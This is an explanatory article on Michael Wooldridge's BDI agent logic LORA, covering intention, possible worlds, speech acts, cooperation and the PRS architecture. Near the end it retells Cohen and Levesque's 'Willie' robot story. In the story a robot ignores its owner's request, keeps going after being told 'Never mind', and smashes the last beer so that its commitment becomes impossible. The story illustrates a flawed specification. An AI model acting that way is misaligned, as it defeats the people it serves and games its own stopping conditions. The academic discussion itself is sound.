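# Michael Wooldridge's logics of rational agents and the belief-desire-intention model

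## What counts as an agent, and what symbolic AI claimed about agents

Michael Wooldridge is a professor at Oxford and one of the founders of research on multi-agent systems, in which several AI systems cooperate, compete or negotiate. Nick Jennings, Vice-Chancellor of Loughborough University, is another founder of the field, according to the Royal Society's *Professor Nicholas Jennings CB FREng FRS*.

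Wooldridge and Jennings's *Intelligent agents* (1995) surveyed the theory and practice of software agents, and tried to establish what an agent is and how to specify its behaviour in logic. People now consider the article the field's defining publication, according to the Royal Academy of Engineering's *Ashall Professor of the Foundations of Artificial Intelligence, University of Oxford*. Much of the later work used the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model, which explains an agent's actions by what it believes, what it wants and what it has committed itself to. Wooldridge's *Reasoning about Rational Agents* (2000) gave the model a formal language, LORA (the Logic of Rational Agents).

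By 1995 the word "agent" had spread well beyond AI. Researchers in robotics, data communications, concurrent systems and user-interface design all used it, but they meant different things by it. Wooldridge and Jennings quote a newspaper's prediction that agent-based computing would be the next significant breakthrough in software, and a forecast by the consultancy Ovum that the agent industry would be worth about US$3.5 billion worldwide by 2000. Carl Hewitt, a pioneer of concurrent programming, had remarked that the question "what is an agent?" is as embarrassing for agent researchers as "what is intelligence?" is for the rest of AI. Wooldridge and Jennings didn't much mind the disagreement so long as people were building useful things, but they worried that "agent" would become a "noise" term. *A Roadmap of Agent Research and Development* (Jennings, Sycara and Wooldridge, 1998) reported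 that several observers feared a backlash like the one AI had suffered in the 1980s.

The 1995 survey opens with three scenes from an unspecified future. In the first, air-traffic control fails in the imaginary country of Ruritania, and the computer systems of neighbouring countries negotiate to handle the affected flights. In the second, a personal digital assistant sorts its user's email by importance and points out a news article about research close to the user's own. It has already obtained the relevant technical report after communicating with other assistants. In the third, the assistant interrupts its user to say that a conference has accepted a paper, and without prompting it looks up the cheapest and most convenient ways to travel there. Wooldridge and Jennings did not claim that any of this was imminent. Still, the scenes are specific enough to check against later systems, and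 the Ovum figure can be checked because it is tied to a date.

### Weak and strong agency

Wooldridge and Jennings separated two uses of the word. The weak notion, which they thought fairly uncontentious, covers any computer system with four properties:

- autonomy: it operates without direct human intervention and has some control over its actions and internal state;
- social ability: it interacts with other agents, and possibly with people, through some communication language;
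- reactivity: it perceives its environment and responds to changes there in a timely fashion;
- pro-activeness: it takes the initiative in pursuit of goals, and does more than respond to events.

A UNIX process with these properties would qualify. Nothing on the list requires intelligence, let alone a mind.

How much the list excludes depends on how strictly one reads it. Jennings and colleagues later tightened the wording, defining an agent as a computer system, situated in some environment, that is capable of flexible autonomous action to meet its design objectives. A thermostat senses and changes a room's temperature without human help, and the UNIX program xbiff watches for new mail and displays an icon when some arrives, but neither is an agent because neither is flexible. The expert system MYCIN is excluded because it did not interact with an environment directly, but got its information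 from a user and gave advice back to a user. Ordinary software objects are not agents either, because an object runs a procedure whenever another object calls it, whereas an agent can refuse a request. This difference was summarized in the slogan "Objects do it for free; agents do it for money". These criteria settle the easy cases, but neither paper specifies where flexibility begins between a thermostat and a digital assistant.

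Under the strong notion, an agent has the four properties of the weak notion, and its designers also conceive of it, or build it, using concepts that normally apply to humans, such as knowledge, belief, intention and obligation. Some researchers also included emotions. Wooldridge and Jennings list other attributes that people sometimes discussed, including veracity (the agent never knowingly passes on false information) and benevolence (it always tries to do what others ask of it). Neither notion requires these attributes, so a system that lies or refuses requests can still be an agent.

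They then sorted the field's work into theories, architectures and languages. A theory is a specification of the properties an agent should have, written in a formalism that lets people reason about them. An architecture is a design for software or hardware that is supposed to satisfy the specification. A language lets programmers write agents using the theorists' concepts. In Yoav Shoham's AGENT0, for example, the programmer gives an agent some initial beliefs, a set of things it can do, and a set of rules. When an incoming message and the agent's current beliefs match a rule, the agent becomes committed to an action. Not everyone accepted this division. Some researchers wanted the agent itself to reason with the logic, and others were doing philosophy. But if a theory is a specification, one can ask how to get from it to a working program, as software engineers do with any specification.

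### The intentional stance

Wooldridge and Jennings asked whether it is just anthropomorphism to say that a program has beliefs, and turned to the philosopher Daniel Dennett for an answer. People explain each other's behaviour by beliefs and wants, for example by saying that Janine took her umbrella because she believed it was going to rain. Taking what Dennett called the intentional stance means explaining and predicting another system in the same way. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, had argued that ascribing beliefs and wants to a machine is legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps someone understand, predict or repair the machine.

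It is easy to ascribe beliefs and desires legitimately. A doctoral thesis by Seel had shown that this can be done consistently even for very simple automata. The survey's example, from Shoham, is a light switch. We can treat the switch as a very cooperative agent that can transmit current at will and does so exactly when it believes that we want current; we tell it our desires by flicking it. Nothing the switch does will ever contradict this description. Most adults would still find it absurd, and Shoham explains that the description is of no use to us because we understand the mechanism well enough to have a simpler one.

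Ascribing beliefs to a system is useful when a mechanical account of it is missing or too unwieldy to use. Even an engineer with a complete technical description of a computer may not use it to explain why a menu appears after a mouse click. Wooldridge and Jennings therefore gave a second definition of an agent, as a system whose simplest consistent description requires the intentional stance.

Oddly, that definition makes agenthood depend partly on what the person describing a system happens to know, so a system could stop being an agent as its engineers came to understand it better. The definition also doesn't match the weak notion of agency. The computer with its menu may well pass the test of simplest description, yet it takes no initiative. Wooldridge and Jennings saw some of the difficulty. They thought being open to intentional description was necessary for agenthood, and they asked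 whether it was also sufficient. The best answer they could find was a master's thesis by Shardlow, who had searched cognitive science for what else an agent needs and found no unified account of it. They adopted the definition anyway. This is defensible for an engineer, because on their view beliefs and desires are "abstraction tools", a short way of describing a complicated program, and someone can use such a tool without deciding whether the program has a mind.

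### Why an agent needs intentions

Wooldridge and Jennings divide the mental attitudes a designer can attribute to an agent into information attitudes, such as belief and knowledge, and pro-attitudes, such as desire, intention and obligation, which guide action. An agent needs at least one of each kind. Belief and desire would be enough, but the philosopher Michael Bratman provided the case for adding intention, which is based on the fact that thinking takes time.

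*Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) starts from the fact that agents have limited computing power and the world can change while they deliberate, which decision theory and AI planning had left out. In decision theory, an agent chooses the course of action with the highest expected utility, given its beliefs and desires. An agent with unlimited computing power could perhaps redo that calculation at every instant. A real agent can't, and the longer it deliberates, the more likely it is that changes in the world will undermine its assumptions. AI planners had a similar problem, because they typically worked out a whole plan as if the world would stay the same in the meantime.

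Bratman's remedy is commitment. In *BDI Logics*, Meyer, Broersen and Herzig (2015) describe a desire as only a potential influence on what someone does, whereas an intention controls conduct. Intentions also have inertia, meaning that they resist reconsideration once formed. For example, a historian who intends to write a book over the next year has a purpose for her thinking, since she now has to find a publisher and clear her mornings. The intention also rules out options that conflict with it, so she doesn't consider a teaching job that would fill those mornings, though she can still consider a walking holiday in August on its merits. If she merely wanted to write a book, every invitation would make her reconsider whether to write it.

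Bratman and colleagues turned the idea into a design for a machine. A compatibility filter checks each new option against the agent's existing plans and normally drops whatever conflicts with them. This check is only useful if it takes much less computation than deliberation. A filter override runs alongside it and holds the conditions that are serious enough to reopen a plan (for the historian, say, the news that a rival has just published the same book). If every surprise triggers the override, the plans no longer save any thinking, but if almost nothing does, the agent continues with plans after changes that should have made it stop.

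Even a well-tuned agent will sometimes reconsider a plan only to keep it, and will sometimes reject an option it would have preferred if it had considered it carefully. Whether commitment is worthwhile depends on how those losses compare with the effort of considering every option, and therefore on how fast the agent's world changes. Plans can also stay partial. An agent can decide to buy a book and choose later between Visa and MasterCard, which makes sense if it can't foresee much.

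Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque, whose logic of intention Wooldridge and Jennings rank among the most influential in the field, drew seven requirements from Bratman:

- intentions pose problems, and the agent has to find ways of achieving them;
- they filter out other intentions that conflict with them;
- the agent tracks whether its intentions succeed, and is inclined to try again when they fail;
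- it believes that its intentions are possible;
- it does not believe that it will fail to bring them about;
- under certain circumstances it believes that it will bring them about;
- it need not intend all their expected side effects.

The last item is the one that gives logicians trouble. Someone who intends to go to the dentist and knows it will hurt does not intend to be hurt.

### Possible worlds

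Ordinary logic fails with sentences about belief. Suppose Janine believes that Cronos is the father of Zeus. Zeus and Jupiter are the same god, so the standard rules let us swap the names and conclude that Janine believes Cronos is the father of Jupiter. That conclusion may be false, because she may never have heard of Jupiter.

The most widely used repair goes back to the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka in 1962, and Wooldridge and Jennings explain it with a game of poker. A player who holds the ace of spades wants to work out what the others have. She could write every possible deal on its own sheet of paper, then throw away each sheet that conflicts with what she knows, starting with those on which she doesn't have the ace of spades. Each remaining sheet is a possible world, and she believes whatever is true on all of them. She has the ace of spades on every remaining sheet, so she believes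 she has it. An opponent has the king of hearts on some sheets but not others, so she has no belief either way about that card. With two players and five cards each, a player who sees only her own hand is left with 1,533,939 hands that the other might hold. Nobody supposes that she stores all these worlds in memory. They describe what she believes and leave open how her memory works.

In the version that logicians use, which is due to Saul Kripke, an accessibility relation R takes the place of the pile. Write wRv when world v fits everything the agent believes in world w. Then:

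*the agent believes φ in w if and only if φ is true in every world v such that wRv.*

Each agent has its own accessibility relation R, and conditions on R correspond to principles about belief. If every world has at least one world accessible from it, the agent never believes both φ and not-φ. If R is transitive (whenever wRv and vRu, also wRu), an agent that believes φ also believes that it believes φ. If R is Euclidean (any two worlds accessible from w are accessible from each other), an agent that doesn't believe φ believes that it doesn't. These three conditions give the standard logic of idealised belief. If every world is also accessible from itself, whatever the agent believes is true, which holds for knowledge but not for belief. Goals can be modelled in the same way, where the accessible worlds are the ways things might be if the agent got what it wanted.

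Possible-worlds semantics has a problem that logicians call logical omniscience. If φ implies ψ, then ψ is true in every world where φ is, so an agent that believes φ must also believe ψ. It must also believe every logical truth, and there are infinitely many. An agent that knows Peano's axioms must therefore know Fermat's Last Theorem, which Wooldridge and Jennings take to follow from them. The same problem applies to goals. If going to the dentist implies suffering pain, a patient who has the goal of going also has the goal of suffering pain.

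This conflicts with Bratman's theory, which starts from agents that can't think everything through. Many researchers formalised the theory with possible-worlds semantics, which treats agents as if they had already thought everything through. Kurt Konolige's deduction model offered an alternative, in which an agent believes only what it can derive from a stored set of sentences using its own inference rules, which may be incomplete. Possible worlds stayed popular largely because the mathematics is convenient, and Wooldridge and Jennings wrote that the problem "cannot be regarded as solved".

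### Symbolic AI and Brooks's reply

A specification still needs a machine that satisfies it, and in 1995 most researchers looked for one in symbolic AI, which builds intelligence from explicit symbols and rules for manipulating them. Symbolic AI is founded on the physical-symbol system hypothesis, which Allen Newell and Herbert Simon formulated in 1976. According to the hypothesis, a physical system is capable of general intelligent action if it combines symbols into structures and runs processes on them, following instructions that are themselves in symbols. Wooldridge and Jennings call an agent built on this idea a deliberative agent. It contains an explicit symbolic model of the world and decides what to do by logical, or at least pseudo-logical, reasoning. In the purest version, a designer writes a theory of rational agency in logic, and the machine uses it to prove theorems about what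 to do next.

They named two obstacles. The transduction problem is to translate the real world into an accurate and adequate symbolic description in time for it to be useful. The representation/reasoning problem is to represent complicated things and processes in symbols, and to get agents to reason with them in time for the results to be useful. They thought most researchers would accept that neither problem was anywhere near solved. Even common sense, which looks trivial, had turned out to be extremely hard to automate.

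Theorem proving and planning can both take too long for an agent that must act promptly. No algorithm can decide, for every formula of first-order logic, whether it is valid, and logics with added operators for belief, desire and time tend to be even harder to compute with. David Chapman showed in 1987 that planning from first principles is also undecidable in many circumstances. Jennings and colleagues describe the problem as "calculative rationality", meaning that the agent eventually produces the action that would have been best when it started computing. Wooldridge and Jennings concluded that building agents as theorem provers was very attractive in theory but, "for the time being at least", unworkable in practice. Their conclusion applies to agents that prove theorems as they run. It doesn't rule out using logic to specify agents.

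Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, went much further. He held that intelligent behaviour needs neither explicit symbolic representations nor explicit abstract reasoning, and that intelligence is an emergent property of certain complex systems. He supported this view with robots whose control program, the subsumption architecture, is a stack of simple behaviours that compete for control of the robot. The most basic behaviours, such as avoiding obstacles, take precedence over the rest. Because the robots don't have to build a symbolic model of the world, much of the transduction problem disappears. Wooldridge and Jennings granted that the robots used very little computation to do things that would have been impressive in a symbolic system.

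The approach had its own limits. An agent without a model has to find everything it needs in its immediate surroundings, so it is hard to see how it could take the long term into account. Small stacks, typically of fewer than ten layers, worked, but Jennings and colleagues report that the interactions in larger ones became too complex to understand.

Wooldridge and Jennings expected symbolic AI to remain dominant, "at least for the near future", mainly for practical reasons. Techniques such as rule-based systems came with tools and methods that software engineers were getting used to, whereas each reactive system had to be hand-crafted through a potentially lengthy period of experiment, which seemed unlikely to work for anything large. Some people had suggested that genetic algorithms or machine learning might take over the hand-crafting, but Wooldridge and Jennings judged that work to be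 at a very early stage. Their practical argument would hold even if Brooks were right about intelligence. Many researchers were already combining the two approaches in hybrid designs. The Procedural Reasoning System, an early BDI program, was one of the best known.

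## How the logic LORA describes beliefs, desires and intentions

LORA is a language for specifying agents. A designer uses it to write down how an agent's beliefs, desires and intentions should relate to each other and to what it does, and can then work out what follows. Bittkowski (2003), in *Spezifikation von Handlungen von Agenten*, a set of seminar slides on Wooldridge's book, describes it as a hybrid of four parts:

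- first-order logic, which states facts about things, such as Open(valve32), and can generalise over them with "every" and "some";
- the operators Bel, Des and Int, where (Bel i φ) means that agent i believes φ, (Des i φ) that it desires φ and (Int i φ) that it intends φ;
- a logic of branching time;
- a logic of actions, which covers who does what and with what effect.

One of the book's examples concerns two agents, i and j, and a valve:

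(Bel i Open(valve32)) → (Int i (Bel j Open(valve32)))

In English, the formula means that if i believes valve 32 is open, then i intends j to believe it too. Agent i may still be wrong about the valve, and may never get a message through to j. A designer who wants j to find out must also specify something about time, for instance by replacing the right-hand side with A◇(Bel j Open(valve32)), which means that in every possible future j eventually believes that the valve is open.

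### Worlds that branch

LORA's treatment of time goes back to Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff of the Australian Artificial Intelligence Institute. Their 1991 paper, *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, extended Computation Tree Logic, which computer scientists used to reason about programs. A possible world in their logic is a tree with one past and many futures. In LORA's notation, A means "on every future", E means "on at least one future", ◇ means "eventually" and □ means "always". In Rao and Georgeff's examples, it is possible that John will eventually visit London (E◇) and that Mary will always live in Australia (E□), and it is inevitable that the world will eventually come to an end (A◇) and that one plus one will always be two (A□).

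The rule for belief is the one from the poker game, with a time added:

*(Bel i φ) is true in world w at time t if and only if φ is true at time t in every world that fits what i believes in w at t.*

Des and Int follow the same rule as Bel, but each has its own accessibility relation. To check whether i intends that j believe the valve is open, we go to every world that fits i's intentions, and from each of those to every world that fits j's beliefs there. The valve has to be open in every world reached in the second step.

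Trees let the logic separate what an agent doesn't know from what it hasn't decided. If Janine doesn't know whether the dentist works on Saturdays, the surgery is open in some of her belief worlds and closed in others. If she hasn't decided whether to go, each of those worlds has a branch on which she goes and another on which she stays at home. Rao and Georgeff compare this to a decision tree, in which chance nodes correspond to different worlds and decision nodes to branches within one world.

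Belief in LORA satisfies the three conditions of the standard logic of idealised belief. Desires and intentions only have to be consistent, so an agent can't desire both φ and not-φ. This is a strange rule for desires, since people often want incompatible things. Rao and Georgeff avoided the problem by using goals, which they defined as chosen desires that are consistent with one another. LORA's Des is closer to a goal in this sense than to an ordinary desire.

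Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is Choice with Commitment* (1990), had done things differently. Each of their worlds is a single line of events, and intention is not a basic notion. They built it from belief, preference, time and action, in steps that Meyer and colleagues give in simplified form:

- an agent has an achievement goal φ if it prefers that φ eventually be true and believes that φ is false now;
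- the goal is persistent if the agent keeps it until it believes that φ is true or that φ never will be;
- the agent intends φ if φ is a persistent goal and the agent believes that it will at some point bring φ about by an action of its own.

Meyer and colleagues find this surprising, because Bratman had argued that nobody can reduce intentions to beliefs and desires. It also fixes one policy about when to give up, since persistence is part of what "intend" means. Rao and Georgeff made intention basic and put the policy into a separate axiom, which a designer can change. For example, their "single-minded" agent keeps an intention until it believes that it has succeeded or stops believing that success is possible:

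Int(A◇φ) → A(Int(A◇φ) U (Bel φ ∨ ¬Bel(E◇φ)))

Here U means "until", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not".

In LORA, Wooldridge follows Rao and Georgeff on trees and intentions. Their 1991 logic dealt with a single agent that does one thing at a time, and he added names for agents, groups of agents and a fuller language of action. The formula (Happens α) is true on a future if the action α is the first thing to happen on it. (Achvs α φ) means that α can happen and that, whenever it does, φ is true afterwards. (Agts α g) means that g is the group that performs α. Simple actions combine into complex ones, as in a programming language: do α and then β, do one or the other, repeat α, or test whether φ is true.

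### How one attitude constrains another

So far, nothing in the logic connects an agent's beliefs with its desires or intentions. A designer connects them by restricting the sets of worlds. For example, suppose that all of an agent's desire worlds are also intention worlds. If the agent intends φ, then φ is true in all its intention worlds, and therefore in all its desire worlds, so it also desires φ. The agent can have more intention worlds than desire worlds but fewer intentions than desires, because fewer statements are true in every world of a larger set.

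Three attitudes give six simple implications, and Wooldridge went through them all. In the table, ⊆ means "lie within".

| Principle | Condition on the worlds | Wooldridge's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| (Int i φ) → (Des i φ) | desire ⊆ intention | Makes sense for a rational agent |
| (Des i φ) → (Int i φ) | intention ⊆ desire | The agent would intend all its options; of no particular interest |
| (Bel i φ) → (Des i φ) | desire ⊆ belief | Too strong, though there may be no sense in wanting the sun not to rise |
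| (Des i φ) → (Bel i φ) | belief ⊆ desire | Wrong: someone who wants to be rich needn't believe that she is |
| (Int i φ) → (Bel i φ) | belief ⊆ intention | Too strong: someone who intends to write a book thinks it possible, not inevitable |
| (Bel i φ) → (Int i φ) | intention ⊆ belief | Wrong: it makes no sense to commit resources to what is already true |

Only the top row is free of these problems. A weaker requirement is that two attitudes don't contradict each other, which only requires their sets of worlds to share a member. If the sets for intention and desire share a world, everything the agent intends is true in that world, so the agent can't desire the opposite. Wooldridge thought even this was sometimes too strong, because an agent that is reconsidering an intention has to entertain options that conflict with it. He thought it reasonable to require consistency between belief and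 desire if we distinguish the present from the future. If you believe it is raining now, there is no point in wanting it not to be raining now, but you can believe that you are poor and want to be rich later.

Researchers have mostly worked with three packages of such principles, which Fasli (2001), in *Heterogeneous BDI Agents I*, sets out as relations between sets:

- strong realism: belief ⊆ desire ⊆ intention, so the agent desires what it intends and believes what it desires;
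- realism, which Cohen and Levesque used: intention ⊆ desire ⊆ belief, so the agent desires what it believes and intends what it desires;
- weak realism: each pair of sets overlaps, so no two attitudes contradict each other.

Fasli calls the corresponding agents cautious, enthusiastic and balanced. Her point is that an air-traffic controller and a stock-exchange trader need different ones.

Rao and Georgeff, who proposed strong realism, apply it only to statements about what is possible, although it appears to include two principles that Wooldridge had just rejected. Each belief world must contain a desire world, which is the same tree with some branches removed. Suppose an agent has the goal that some future should lead to wealth. Every desire world then has a branch that leads to wealth, so every belief world has one too. The agent therefore believes that wealth is possible, but it doesn't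 have to believe that it is rich or ever will be.

### Janine at the dentist

The best-known test of these principles is the side-effect problem. If Janine intends to have a tooth pulled and believes this will hurt, it should not follow in the logic that she intends the pain.

Three possible worlds show what each principle implies. In w1 the dentist pulls the tooth and it hurts, in w2 the dentist pulls it painlessly, and in w3 the dentist doesn't pull it and there is no pain. Janine believes that having a tooth pulled hurts, so w2 is not among her belief worlds. She intends to have the tooth pulled, so w3 is not among her intention worlds.

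Under realism, her intention worlds must lie within her belief worlds. This also excludes w2, so w1 is her only intention world. There is pain in w1, so she intends the pain. In an example from Fasli, someone who intends to bomb a weapons factory and believes that this will kill the children in a nearby school must also intend to kill the children.

Cohen and Levesque answered that Janine's goal of pain isn't persistent. If she came to believe that the extraction wouldn't hurt, she would drop that goal but keep the goal of having the tooth extracted. Rao and Georgeff object that this works only if her belief changes, so a patient who always believes that extractions hurt would still intend the pain.

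Strong realism allows a different arrangement, with belief {w1}, desire {w1} and intention {w1, w2}. The dentist pulls the tooth in both intention worlds, but it hurts in only one, so Janine intends the extraction and not the pain. However, her belief worlds now lie within her intention worlds, which means that she believes whatever she intends. She can't intend to have the tooth out without believing that it will come out. (Rao and Georgeff's version with trees is milder, and she would only have to believe that it might.)

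Her belief worlds could instead be {w1, w3}, with her desire worlds still {w1} and her intention worlds still {w1, w2}. She still believes that extractions hurt, because there is no extraction in w3, but she also allows that the appointment may fall through. She intends the extraction without intending the pain and without being sure of success. Both arrangements have the flaw that she desires the pain, because w1 is her only desire world. Adding w2 to her desire worlds removes this flaw. The result is weak realism plus the one implication that Wooldridge endorsed, that agents desire what they intend. It is also one of four designs that Fasli proposed for "bold" agents, which adopt intentions without being certain that they can achieve them.

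This solution depends on w2, a world with a painless extraction, which Janine believes is impossible. It seems odd that someone's intentions should range over worlds she has ruled out, but less odd if we read the intention worlds as a record of her commitments, which don't include pain, rather than as a forecast. The model allows the right answer, but it doesn't explain why the pain is a side effect and the extraction is not, since a designer could equally well choose worlds in which she intends both.

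### Logical omniscience

World w2 separates the extraction from the pain because a painless extraction is logically possible. But no choice of worlds can separate φ from its logical consequences, since they hold in every world where φ does. This is logical omniscience again, which Wooldridge calls undesirable in the slides for *An Introduction to Multiagent Systems*.

Fasli notes that the problem affects desire and intention as well as belief. Janine therefore intends that it will either rain or not rain tomorrow, along with infinitely many other tautologies. This is arguably worse than believing them all, as a perfect reasoner would, because no one needs to do anything to make a tautology true.

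Rao and Georgeff mention one repair, the minimal models of the logician Brian Chellas, which list the propositions an agent accepts instead of deriving them from a set of worlds. An agent can then accept φ without accepting everything that φ implies, though it must still accept every sentence logically equivalent to φ. Hector Levesque proposed another repair, which separates the explicit beliefs an agent holds from its implicit beliefs, which include everything that follows from the explicit ones. He interpreted explicit beliefs with partial situations, which can leave a sentence neither true nor false, so an agent doesn't have to explicitly believe every logical truth. Levesque's proposal, like Konolige's deduction model with its limited inference rules, is about belief, and an account of intention would need something similar.

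LORA keeps the standard semantics, and Wooldridge wrote that all the book's formalisations of mental states "represent idealizations of true states of affairs". Combining four logics in one also makes LORA hard to axiomatise. Rao and Georgeff (1998), in *Decision procedures for BDI logics*, gave a family of BDI logics complete sets of axioms, from which one can prove every valid formula, and procedures for testing whether a formula can be true. LORA has no complete set of axioms, and a reviewer of Wooldridge's book saw little hope of finding one for so complex a logic. One can still prove particular theorems in LORA, but can't rely on a machine to settle every question about a specification.

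### Informing and requesting

The book goes on to use the logic for communication. Following the philosophers John Austin and John Searle, it treats an utterance as an action that changes the world. What it changes is somebody's mental state, and since other agents control their own minds, the speaker can only try. LORA therefore starts from Cohen and Levesque's definition of an attempt. In Bittkowski's version, agent i attempts to bring about φ by doing α, and at least to bring about ψ, when:

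- i believes that φ is false;
- i is the one who does α;
- i desires that α achieve φ;
- i intends that α achieve ψ;
- i then does α.

The speaker desires the full effect but intends only the smaller one, which Cohen and Levesque describe as what it takes to make an honest effort.

A speaker who informs a group of φ is attempting to make φ a mutual belief in the group, meaning that everyone believes it, everyone believes that everyone believes it, and so on without end. The speaker aims at least to create a mutual belief that the speaker intends this. If agent i tells agent j that valve 32 is open and j doesn't trust i, then j at least knows what i was trying to do. Requesting works the same way, except that the desired effect is a mutual intention. When i asks j to close the valve, i is trying to get j to intend to close it, or at least to make j aware that i intends this.

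Other speech acts follow from these two. Bittkowski illustrates some of them with players in a game of Settlers. When a player asks another whether she has wood, he is requesting that he come to believe either that she has some or that she doesn't. A player agrees to a proposal by informing the other player that he intends to carry it out, and refuses by informing them that he doesn't.

The definition of informing doesn't require the speaker to believe φ, so a lie can satisfy it too. It also allows the action to be a sentence, a data packet or a gesture.

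### Cooperation in four stages

In *The Cooperative Problem-Solving Process* (1999), Wooldridge and Jennings describe how agents come to work together, using the same idea of an attempt. Their logic is a close relative of LORA in which belief and goals are basic and intention is a kind of commitment. They wanted a theory in which agents are free to refuse and cooperation can fail. They also wanted it to cover the agents' internal states, because behaviour alone doesn't show whether agents are cooperating. In an example they borrow from Searle, people in a park all run to the same tree when it starts to rain, each to stay dry. Dancers might make exactly the same movements because the choreography requires it, but only the dancers share a goal.

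**Recognition.** An agent has a goal, such as moving a heavy object, and believes that it hasn't yet been achieved. It has a particular group in mind that it believes can achieve the goal. Either the agent can't achieve the goal alone, or it would rather not perform any of the actions that would work (it could lift the object, but would hurt its back). To be able to do something, an agent must know which action will do it, or know of an action that will let it find out. Wooldridge and Jennings concede that requiring a particular group may be too strong, since it excludes an agent that broadcasts a request and waits for offers.

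In **team formation**, the agent attempts to produce a mutual belief in the group that together they can achieve the goal, and that each member is committed to it for as long as the first agent still has the goal. At a minimum, the agent makes the group aware that it has the goal and thinks they can achieve it. The model leaves open why the others might agree, which depends on the application.

In the plan formation stage, the group tries to agree on a joint plan. Wooldridge and Jennings judged negotiation too complex to formalise in full, so they specify only the minimum. Some member must propose a course of action that it believes would work, and the group must become aware of this. Members who favour or oppose a plan make their preferences known.

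In team action, the group jointly intends the agreed action, and a convention determines when the members may stop. If a member comes to believe that the goal has been achieved, that it has become impossible or that the reason for it no longer holds, that member must adopt the goal of getting the group to mutually believe this. The joint commitment ends only when the group does.

The model's main improvement on earlier work by Levesque, Cohen and Nunes is that it separates the commitment from the convention, so a designer can write different conventions for different teams without changing the definition of commitment. The earlier definition of joint commitment had the stopping conditions built in.

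The model is still highly idealised. Its agents never lie about their goals or preferences. Its stages run in one direction, although a real team whose plan fails would go back and negotiate again. The most serious gap is that every stage after recognition depends on mutual belief, which agents can't attain in any system where messages may get lost. Wooldridge and Jennings knew this and treated mutual belief as an idealisation. They also didn't expect anyone to run the logic directly, because it is extremely hard to compute whether its formulas can be satisfied. They offered the model as a specification and left programmers to derive data structures and algorithms from it.

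## How belief-desire-intention programs run, and how far the logic describes them

Alongside the logic, Wooldridge's 2000 book gives a control loop, a short program that fixes the order in which an agent senses, thinks and acts. Schut and Wooldridge, in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration* (2001), give a compact version of it. The agent has a set of beliefs B, a set of intentions I and a plan, and it repeats these steps for as long as it runs:

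1. Get the next percept, meaning whatever the sensors report.
2. Update B to fit the percept.
3. Decide whether to reconsider the intentions. If not, go to step 7.
4. Generate a set of options D from B and I.
5. Filter the options, using B, D and I, to get a new set of intentions I.
6. If the current plan no longer suits B and I, make a new one.
7. Execute the next action in the plan, if there is one, and return to step 1.

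The options in step 4 are the agent's desires. The agent works them out afresh each time it deliberates, whereas its beliefs and intentions carry over from one pass to the next.

*Practical Reasoning*, a set of lecture slides for Wooldridge's textbook, explains the loop's checks by adding them one at a time. The first agent observes the world, picks an intention, makes a plan and executes all of it without observing again. It carries on even if the plan has stopped working, so the next version checks the plan after every action and replans if necessary. That version can still pursue a goal that it has already reached or can no longer reach, so the slides add a check for both cases. The agent also needs to notice when a better goal comes along, but if it deliberated after every action, it might spend too long deliberating to achieve anything. The last addition, step 3, is therefore a quick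 test of whether deliberation is worth the time.

### The Procedural Reasoning System

The loop doesn't specify how to generate options or filter them, and either step could take arbitrarily long. Rao and Georgeff, in *BDI Agents* (1995), describe a similar loop and concede that it isn't practical as it stands. It assumes that agents are logically omniscient, which no real program can be. The Procedural Reasoning System (PRS), which Georgeff and Amy Lansky developed in the 1980s, avoids the problem by limiting what an agent can represent.

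In the simplified version of PRS that Rao and Georgeff describe, an agent's beliefs are a list of plain facts about the current state of the world, with no "or" or "if" statements. Programmers write the agent's plans in advance and store them in a plan library. Each plan has an invocation condition (the event that triggers it), a precondition (what the agent must believe before using it) and a body, which lists actions and subgoals. An intention is a stack of plans, in which the plan for a subgoal sits on top of the plan that needs it. An agent can have several stacks at once, some running and others suspended.

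Suppose someone asks a household robot for a beer. The robot believes that there is beer in the fridge and in the cellar. The request joins a queue of events and triggers two plans, one for each place. Both plans' preconditions hold, so the robot has two options. It chooses the fridge, which is nearer, and starts a stack with that plan. The first item in the plan's body is a subgoal, to be at the fridge. This triggers a plan for moving around the house, which goes on top of the stack. The robot executes one step of the movement plan per cycle and checks for new events between steps. When it arrives, the movement plan comes off the stack and the robot opens the fridge.

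The robot finds the fridge empty and deletes its belief that there is beer in it. Its plan fails because the next action was to take a bottle. But the robot still believes that it can bring a beer, so it keeps the intention and searches its plan library again. Only the cellar plan's precondition is now true, so the robot sets off for the cellar. If that is empty too, no plan applies and the robot drops the intention. Even if there is a shop across the road, the robot can't consider going there if its library has no plan for buying beer. It also can't store the information that the beer is in either the fridge or the cellar, because its beliefs can't contain "or".

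IRMA (the Intelligent Resource-bounded Machine Architecture), Bratman and colleagues' design with the compatibility filter, also has a plan library and explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. It leaves more to reasoning than PRS, which runs fast because its programmers have already done most of the planning. In IRMA, a means-ends analyser works out which plans might achieve an intention, and an opportunity analyser looks for new options when the world changes. Rao and Georgeff thought IRMA was too abstract to use as a practical system.

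### When to drop an intention

The robot in the example is single-minded in Rao and Georgeff's sense, so it gives up when it no longer believes that it can get a beer. A blindly committed robot would stop only when it believed it had succeeded, so it would go on searching a house with no beer in it. An open-minded agent, as Rao and Georgeff define it, also drops an intention when its desires change. (The slides define it as an agent that keeps an intention for as long as it believes the intention possible, which barely differs from single-mindedness.)

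Cohen and Levesque illustrated the difficulty with a story about a robot called Willie, which the slides quote. Willie's owner asks for a beer, but Willie decides to do something else. The manufacturer makes Willie more committed, and now it brings the beer even though the owner has said "Never mind." After another repair, Willie fetches the owner's last beer, smashes the bottle and leaves. Its specification required it to keep a commitment until the commitment was fulfilled or became impossible to fulfil, and smashing the bottle made it impossible. Open-mindedness would fix the second failure. None of the three strategies rules out the third, because they limit when an agent may drop an intention but don't forbid the agent to create those circumstances.

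Single-mindedness can still be a sensible policy. In OASIS, an air-traffic management system that Rao and Georgeff describe, an agent decides the order in which aircraft land. The agent keeps to an order until all the aircraft have landed, or until it no longer believes that the next one can meet its assigned time. Under classical decision theory, it would have to recalculate the whole sequence whenever the wind changed, even if every aircraft could still land on schedule.

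### Bold and cautious agents

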